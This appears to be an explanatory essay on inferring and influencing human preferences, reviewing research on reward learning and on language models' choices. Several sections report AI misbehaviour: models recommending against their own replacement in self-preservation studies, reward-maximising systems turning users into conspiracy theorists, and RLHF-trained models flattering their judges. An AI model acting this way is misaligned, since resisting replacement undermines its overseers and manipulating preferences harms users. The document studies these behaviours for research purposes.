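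This could harm a person whom a machine is trying to help. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make the result at least half as bad as the worst possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake or what people are likely to want. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some such assumptions.

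Later researchers have tried to learn the planner and the reward together. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the researchers on one project either assumed that people are close to noisily rational or trained the machine on examples in which the planner's goals were already available. In both cases, the researchers supplied some of the information that behaviour couldn't provide.

Other kinds of evidence can replace some assumptions. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use the time that people take to choose. Suppose a woman picks x over y 60 per cent of the time. She may still prefer y on average. If the difference in utility between x and y is +1 on 60 per cent of occasions and −2 on the other 40 per cent, the average is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Psychologists have found that people choose faster when the difference between the options is larger, so in this case she would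 pick y quickly and x slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if she picks x with probability p greater than 1/2, and

F(y, t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] F(x, t) for every time t,

then x is at least as good for her on average. Here F(y, t) is the share of her choices of y that she makes within time t, and F(x, t) is the same for x. When p is 0.6, the fraction is 1.5. The woman in the example fails this condition, so the observer draws no conclusion and avoids a mistake.

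Response times help with random errors, but not with a mistake that someone makes quickly every time. They also can't show whether Ana's tastes or her circumstances have changed, because either change could make a choice easy. An observer could ask her instead, but her answers are behaviour too, and relying on them means assuming that she knows what she wants and says so.

### Language models and their own shutdown

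Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times in separate conversations, which they could never do with Ana. Some questions concern the model's own circumstances, since a developer may retrain, restrict, replace or shut it down. The answers may have practical consequences, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds "retirement interviews" with models it is about to withdraw and has considered honouring the preferences they express where possible. Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, was the first to go through the full process.

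Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled trios of outcomes formed a cycle. The researchers also described futures in which the model would come to prefer an outcome it now ranked lower. Larger models had a stronger tendency to rank drastic reversals below mild ones. Like someone who follows Isaacs's rule, these models judged a change of preferences by the preferences they already had. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

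Tests on other subjects have given conflicting results on whether one ordering is enough. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices on average, but the paper also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found cycles that a single noisy ordering could not explain. When they asked the model GPT-OSS 20B whom a runaway car should hit, it tended to pick a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of orderings, in which the model uses one of several for each answer, often predicted the answers better. But some models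 also needed several orderings to account for their answers about which of two cities has more people, so a mixture may reflect uncertainty or guesswork rather than several sets of values.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested choices that had consequences for the models making them. They told each model to maximise its points in a game where it could pick 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought an unwelcome consequence: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In the sixth, picking 2 brought free time. The researchers varied the intensity of the consequence from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times at every level. They tested eight models on all six versions, for a total of 48 combinations.

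| How choices changed as the intensity rose | Combinations |
|---|---|
| gradual, orderly shift | 1 |
| sharp switch at some level | 4 |
| weak or irregular change | 17 |
| no detectable trade-off | 26 |

Mikaelson and colleagues count only the first five combinations as coherent and conclude that current models lack unified preferences, but their results don't quite establish this. A model that always takes the three points makes no trade-off, but its choices still fit an ordering that puts points first, as instructed in the prompt. The study also never had models choose between shutdown and oversight, so it could hardly have revealed a cycle between them.

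Some models' answers suggest part of an ordering. The curves fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices imply that at level 5 it took the three points about four times in five when they came with oversight, and hardly ever when they came with shutdown. If its choices are transitive, it prefers three points with that level of oversight to a smaller, safe score, and prefers the safe score to three points with that level of shutdown risk. Other answers look more like reactions to a word. The curve for GPT-4o implies that in the shutdown version it took the three points only about one time in ten even at level 0, which was supposed to mean no risk of shutdown.

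In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) came closer to Ana's problem by having models judge the same choice from two positions. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a company is deciding whether to replace one AI system with another that scores slightly better on average. The model answers once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores each time. The researchers counted how often it recommended keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second.

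Among 23 models, the rate of such reversals ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4, and 13 models exceeded 40 per cent. A model that answered at random would reverse in this direction a quarter of the time, so a rate of 25 per cent means little by itself. But random answers would produce the opposite reversal just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found it extremely rare. They also asked models to choose as outsiders, with no role. When the scores were close, models without a role often kept the old system too, which is reasonable if switching has drawbacks. As the gap widened, they chose the new system, but the models that reversed most often still resisted it when given the role of the old one.

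A reversal is inconsistent with any ranking of the two systems by merit, but it fits a single ordering in which "the system I am is in use" ranks above "the other system is in use". Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one reduced the rate of reversals from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent in one model, and from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent in a related model that reasons at length before answering. We would expect this if the ordering depended on what counts as the same system. However, the prompt had told the model which system it was, so its answers may simply have favoured that system as part of the role it was assigned.

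A low reversal rate is also ambiguous. In a further test with real products and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced between 51 and 100 per cent of the time, even by some models with worse scores. It may have reversed so seldom in the main test because it tends to accept replacement by any challenger, rather than because it weighed the scores the same way from both sides.

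## AI systems that learn preferences and also change them

An AI system that chooses what Ana reads, or talks to her every day, may change her tastes, whereas someone who studies her shopping to learn them usually doesn't. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any unhealthy food she asks for in future. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. It is hard to say which instruction the assistant should follow. Suppose also that its developers trained it to keep her satisfied over the long run, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice may end up truly satisfied with her diet, partly because the assistant talked her out of her original wish to avoid unhealthy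 food.

Her satisfaction is then poor evidence that the assistant served her well, just as Mary's contentment with her health plan didn't show that her employer had picked the right one. But here the change can happen without anyone intending it. If developers reward a system for satisfying people, it can earn more reward by finding out what they want, or by making them want things that are easier to provide.

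Writing or talking with an AI can change people's opinions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short dialogues with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Both results are changes in opinion, which are easier to measure than changes in what people ultimately want.

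### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll and colleagues gave the problem a formal language that later work has built on. They start from the Markov decision process, the kind of model we used for Ana's flat, caravan and cottage, in which a single reward function scores every step. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

- a set of world states s
- a set of cognitive states θ, which cover whatever affects the person's ratings, including her moods and beliefs as well as her tastes
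- a set of actions a that the AI system can take
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next world state and cognitive state, given the present ones and the action
- a reward function R(s, a; θ) for each cognitive state, which says how highly a person in that state rates each action

In the paper's main example, the system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy content. Showing it makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and not showing it returns him to his original state.

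| | Do nothing | Show the content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Changed Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while changed Bob wants the system to always show it to him, even if he stopped being one.

A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total when R(s, a; θ) scores every step, including steps at which the person is in a different cognitive state. The best policy by original Bob's scores is never to show the content, while the best by changed Bob's is always to show it. This problem is normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. When one policy is optimal with respect to all of them, it is the obvious choice for the system, even if the person's preferences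 differ between those states in other ways.

In an ambiguous case, designers have to choose an objective, which combines the scores into one total for each possible course of events.

### Scoring by current reactions or by initial preferences

One natural objective, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, scores each step by the reward function Bob has at that step. Many recommender systems work similarly, since developers train them to maximise clicks or viewing time, which reflect how users feel in the moment.

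Suppose Bob starts in his original state and there are H steps. If the system never shows him the content, the total is 10H. If it shows the content every time, original Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and changed Bob scores each later one at 100, so the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

Over two steps this comes to 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it comes to 100 compared with 30, and over ten steps it comes to 800 compared with 100. So over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under this objective is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

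Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and the change from one to the other is irreversible. If the best possible long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy under real-time reward causes the change, provided the horizon is long enough.

A short horizon would protect Bob, but it can cause other harm. Clickbait gets a good reaction at first but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that optimizes only for the next click will serve clickbait that a system with a longer horizon would avoid. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

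Another natural objective scores every step by the reward function Bob starts with. If he starts in his original state, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to show him the content at every step. If he somehow returns to his original state, the system will convert him again, although he would now object. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system on Bob's latest preferences may not help, since by then he will ask for more of the same. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have questioned them.

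Scoring outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also lead a system to change those preferences. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has a great ambition to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would hate being a poet. If the assistant scores outcomes by his initial preferences, it should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

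### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, most of which have rough counterparts in earlier work. The table shows what the system would do for Bob and Derek under each objective.

| Objective | How it scores a step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | by his reward function at that step | show the content | leave him alone |
| Final reward | by the reward function he ends up with | show the content | push him until the last step |
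| Initial reward | by the reward function he starts with | do nothing if he starts in his original state, otherwise show the content | push him |
| Natural shifts reward | by the reward function he would have had at that step without the system | do nothing | push him |
| Constrained real-time reward | as for real-time reward, but only policies that leave the evolution of his reward function unaltered are allowed | do nothing | leave him alone |
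| Myopic reward | by his present reward function, ignoring later steps | do nothing while he is in his original state, otherwise show the content | push him |
| Privileged reward | by one reward function that the designer considers correct | depends on the designer's choice | depends on the designer's choice |
| ParetoUD | by every reward function he could have, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | do nothing | leave him alone |

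Final reward permits even more influence than real-time reward. Under this objective, the system should convert Bob even if there is only one step, because Bob will be a conspiracy theorist when he judges that step. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its finished answers. The model can get a better rating by giving a better answer or by flattering the person who judges it.

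The privileged reward function might be the one a person would have if they knew more and thought more clearly, but nobody can put a person into that state to ask them. Inferring it from ordinary behaviour would require knowing which of the person's choices were mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this can't be determined from behaviour alone.

Only two of the objectives, the constrained objective and ParetoUD, protect both Bob and Derek, and Carroll and colleagues devised both. The constrained objective forbids any influence on the person's reward function, which would also rule out much of what a good teacher or therapist does. ParetoUD allows influence that every possible self would welcome. It takes the policies that score at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable reward function, then discards any policy that another in the set beats under at least one reward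 function and at least matches under the rest.

The problem with ParetoUD is that inaction always passes and is often the only policy that does. A single exposure would lower original Bob's score by 110 points, so the system must never show him the content, even though changed Bob gives that policy the lowest possible score. This result depends entirely on comparing policies with inaction. If the system normally showed the content at every step, and we compared other policies with that, changed Bob would veto every alternative.

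### Putting Bob's tastes into the world state

One could try to remove the ambiguity by describing the world state more fully, as some theorists would do with Ana's options. If the state included Bob's tastes, one reward function could score every combination of circumstances, tastes and actions.

Carroll and colleagues answer that someone still has to choose the scores. When original Bob sees the content and becomes a conspiracy theorist, the enlarged world state records his tastes before and after that step, and the two sets of tastes give the step different values. If we score each step by the tastes he has before it, we get real-time reward, under which the system converts him. If we use anything else, we have chosen one of the other objectives. Carroll and colleagues also prove that if an objective gives each history a total, we can rewrite it as a single fixed reward function, as long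 as the world state contains the whole history. Since this is true of all such objectives, it gives us no reason to choose one of them. Broome made much the same point against Harsanyi.

We can't settle the matter from the numbers in the table either. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has some energy she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her exactly Bob's scores, with nudges in place of conspiracy content. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no objective that uses only the structure of the model can lead to both choices. The model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, and designers would have to identify that difference and include it for every kind of influence a system might have.

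As with Pettigrew's averages, the conclusion about Bob depends on the scale we use for each self. A defender of real-time reward might accept that conclusion because, if the scores are right, Bob gains far more from the later exposures than he loses from the first. But if we divided all of changed Bob's scores by 20, each later exposure would be worth 5, less than the 10 for doing nothing, so conversion would never be worthwhile. ParetoUD avoids this weakness because it compares policies only within each reward function.

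Perhaps original Bob should score the first exposure by everything that will follow from it. Over ten steps, he could prevent his conversion by scoring that exposure at −900 instead of −100. But if changed Bob may do the same, he can score each later exposure at 200 and make conversion worthwhile again. Neither of them then has a reason to stop making his scores more extreme.

Maximizing real-time reward can even rule out a policy that both selves rank first. Suppose original Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and exposure at 0, while changed Bob scores them at 110 and 100. Both prefer that the system never show the content. Over two steps, doing nothing yields 20, but exposing him once and then stopping yields 0 + 110 = 110, because exposure changes him into someone who gives higher scores.

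Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective will suit every case. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably well without a theory of how to weigh a friend's past wishes against her future ones.

### Limits on how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran think it is unrealistic to try to prevent AI systems from influencing preferences, and propose limiting the influence instead. Their constraint compares the preferences a person is expected to have at time t with those she would be expected to have under some baseline policy. Call the distance between them D(t). The system may follow a policy only if

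Σ D(t) ≤ B and D(t) ≤ δ for every t,

where B is a total budget for influence and δ is a cap on each step.

Suppose Ana's liking for quiet evenings, measured from 0 to 100, would stay at 40 without her reading app. The app raises it to 50 in the first month and holds it there, so D(t) is 10 every month. If δ is 10 and B is 100, the app stays within the cap but exceeds the budget in the eleventh month, although her liking hasn't changed since the first.

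Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change. As written, though, it limits how far preferences may be from the baseline at any one time, so it allows a sudden jump of 10 points. To limit speed, they would have to cap the change from one month to the next. Using expected preferences leaves another gap, at least if D(t) is the ordinary distance between two averages. An app that was equally likely to move Ana's liking to 0 or to 80 would leave her expected liking at 40, and so use none of its budget.

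The choice of baseline is harder to fix. For a news feed, the natural baseline may be a system that intervenes as little as possible. For a teaching program, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor, who is supposed to change what pupils care about. They accept that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since helping them would count as a departure to be limited. So the designer has to decide which changes are improvements before setting the limit.

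Another of their constraints requires that a person's final preferences not lead them to regret the whole course of events too much. Bob's changed preferences would easily meet this requirement. A further constraint forbids the system to increase the expected error in the factual beliefs on which preferences depend. This constraint distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy content is likely to give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any. It would not help with Ana's case, because she could come to prefer quiet to concerts without any factual error.

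### Assistants that remember old values

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, study a slower kind of influence. In their model, each person has a personal assistant that keeps a record of her values and draws her back towards it. Meanwhile society changes, and the values that would suit her best change with it. For one person and one assistant, the model is

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
dM/dt = λ(V − M).

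Here V stands for her values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the values that suit current conditions. w is how quickly she adapts to society, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls on her. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they grant that the term is unusual and that one could see α as a kind of influence.

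If E moves in one direction at a constant speed v, she ends up behind it by

v(α + λ)/(λw).

With the default values in their simulations (v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), she trails by 0.04 if the assistant has no pull, by 0.08 if α is 0.1, and by 0.24 if α is 0.5.

She gets no warning of this from her assistant, because its record is always v/λ behind her own values (0.02 in this example), however strongly it pulls. In the model, people use an assistant more when its record is close to their values, so she keeps trusting it while both fall further behind. When Tomašev and colleagues simulated a sudden and extreme change in society, people with α at 0.1 recovered quickly. Those with α at 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

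The lag follows almost directly from the assumption that an assistant can pull people only towards their past. In the model, people also benefit most from values that suit current conditions. If society became crueller, someone whose assistant held her to her old values would count as worse off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, and say they make no ethical claims. Their result is best read as a warning about delay, which may be good or bad depending on how society is changing.

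Faster updating reduces the delay. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while α stays at 0.5, the lag falls from 0.24 to 0.08. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people keep learning from the world around them, so an assistant that updates quickly soon picks up what they have learned. In Bob's model, by contrast, retraining won't free him from lock-in because no other influence brings him back while the system keeps showing him the content.

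Rapid updating has a drawback, because some changes in people's answers don't reflect a change in their preferences. An assistant that updated its record after every answer would treat changes caused by fatigue the same as those caused by reflection. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow a doctor who has reconsidered who should get a kidney, but not one who is tired. They leave open whether it should follow the doctor's earlier view, the later one, some average of the two, or neither.

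### Turning down a song one likes

People can also try to influence the system. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users who deliberately choose whether to engage with something but then follow their impulses about how long to stay, and an algorithm that optimises for the time they spend. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Once she starts listening to the singer, she continues for a long time, so the algorithm has an incentive to keep recommending the singer.

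Suppose the singer is worth 8 to her each time and calm music is worth 10. Other users like the singer so much that the algorithm recommends those songs to everyone at first. If she refuses, she gets nothing this time, but the algorithm learns what kind of user she is and plays calm music from then on. Refusing therefore costs her 8 now and gains her 2 on each later occasion. Shirali proves that in such cases it is worthwhile only if her horizon, meaning roughly how many recommendations ahead she takes into account, is longer than

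r(calm) / [r(calm) − r(singer)] = 10/2 = 5.

If calm music were worth only 9 to her, the horizon would have to exceed 9. A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts the singer every time, which is the behaviour the algorithm was built to maximise.

A small button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it were a slight nuisance. She could then listen to the singer some of the time and still make her wishes known. Suppose the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button costs her 1. By Shirali's formula, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to

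[10 − (8 × 1/2 − 1)] / 2 = 3.5.

The woman's interests stay fixed throughout the session, so the algorithm changes only her behavior. Even so, her choices can mislead anyone who tries to infer her preferences from them. She refuses a singer she likes, and would rather hear than nothing, because she is thinking about what the algorithm will do next. An observer who didn't account for this would conclude that she prefers silence. If listening also made her fonder of the singer, as choosing seems to make people fonder of what they choose, she would have less reason to refuse with every song she accepted.

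### Changing the answers without changing the wants

Developers also influence the preferences people report by how they design the questions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this on purpose in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A system that learns a reward function from people's comparisons has to assume something about how people compare options, and it will learn the wrong rewards if that assumption is false. Researchers usually look for a more accurate assumption, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's comparisons fit the assumption without changing what people valued.

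Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. Paths can be compared by the points collected along them or by how good the driver's decisions were. Suppose one path takes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, while the other takes three moves towards the destination. The first scores higher, at −2 against −3, but it is the worse decision because it leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination.

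The researchers tried to shift some people towards one method or the other and compared them with people left to judge as they liked.

| What the researchers did | People in each group | Shift towards points | Shift towards quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure beside each path | 39 for points, 43 for decisions, 42 left alone | clear (p < 0.01) | clear (p < 0.01) |
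| Taught the method | 10 | clear (p < 0.01) | clear (p < 0.01) |
| Taught the method, then switched to a new game | 10 | clear (p < 0.01) | none |
| Changed the wording of the question | 9 | small (p < 0.05) | slight, not significant |

In the last row, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The failure in the third row may be due to fatigue, since working out how good a decision is takes effort and people then had to learn a second game. People also tended to judge by decision quality without prompting, which left less room for improvement.

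The groups were small, and the statistical tests treated each comparison as independent, although each person made dozens of them. A few unusual participants could therefore affect the results more than the p-values reflect. The shifts usually helped a system learn rewards that led to good play. However, when the researchers taught people to judge by points, the system learned poorly from their answers, even though the answers fitted its assumption better.

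In another experiment, the vehicle could enter tunnels that led to random places, and ten people answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped this would make people consider both the points collected and the vehicle's prospects from where it ended up. This did not happen to a significant degree, but people did shift significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions.

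Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could detect this side effect because they had set the value of every coin and every move themselves. Nobody has a list of what Ana values. If she answers differently when an assistant rewords its question about the village, she may want something different, or she may only have understood the question differently.
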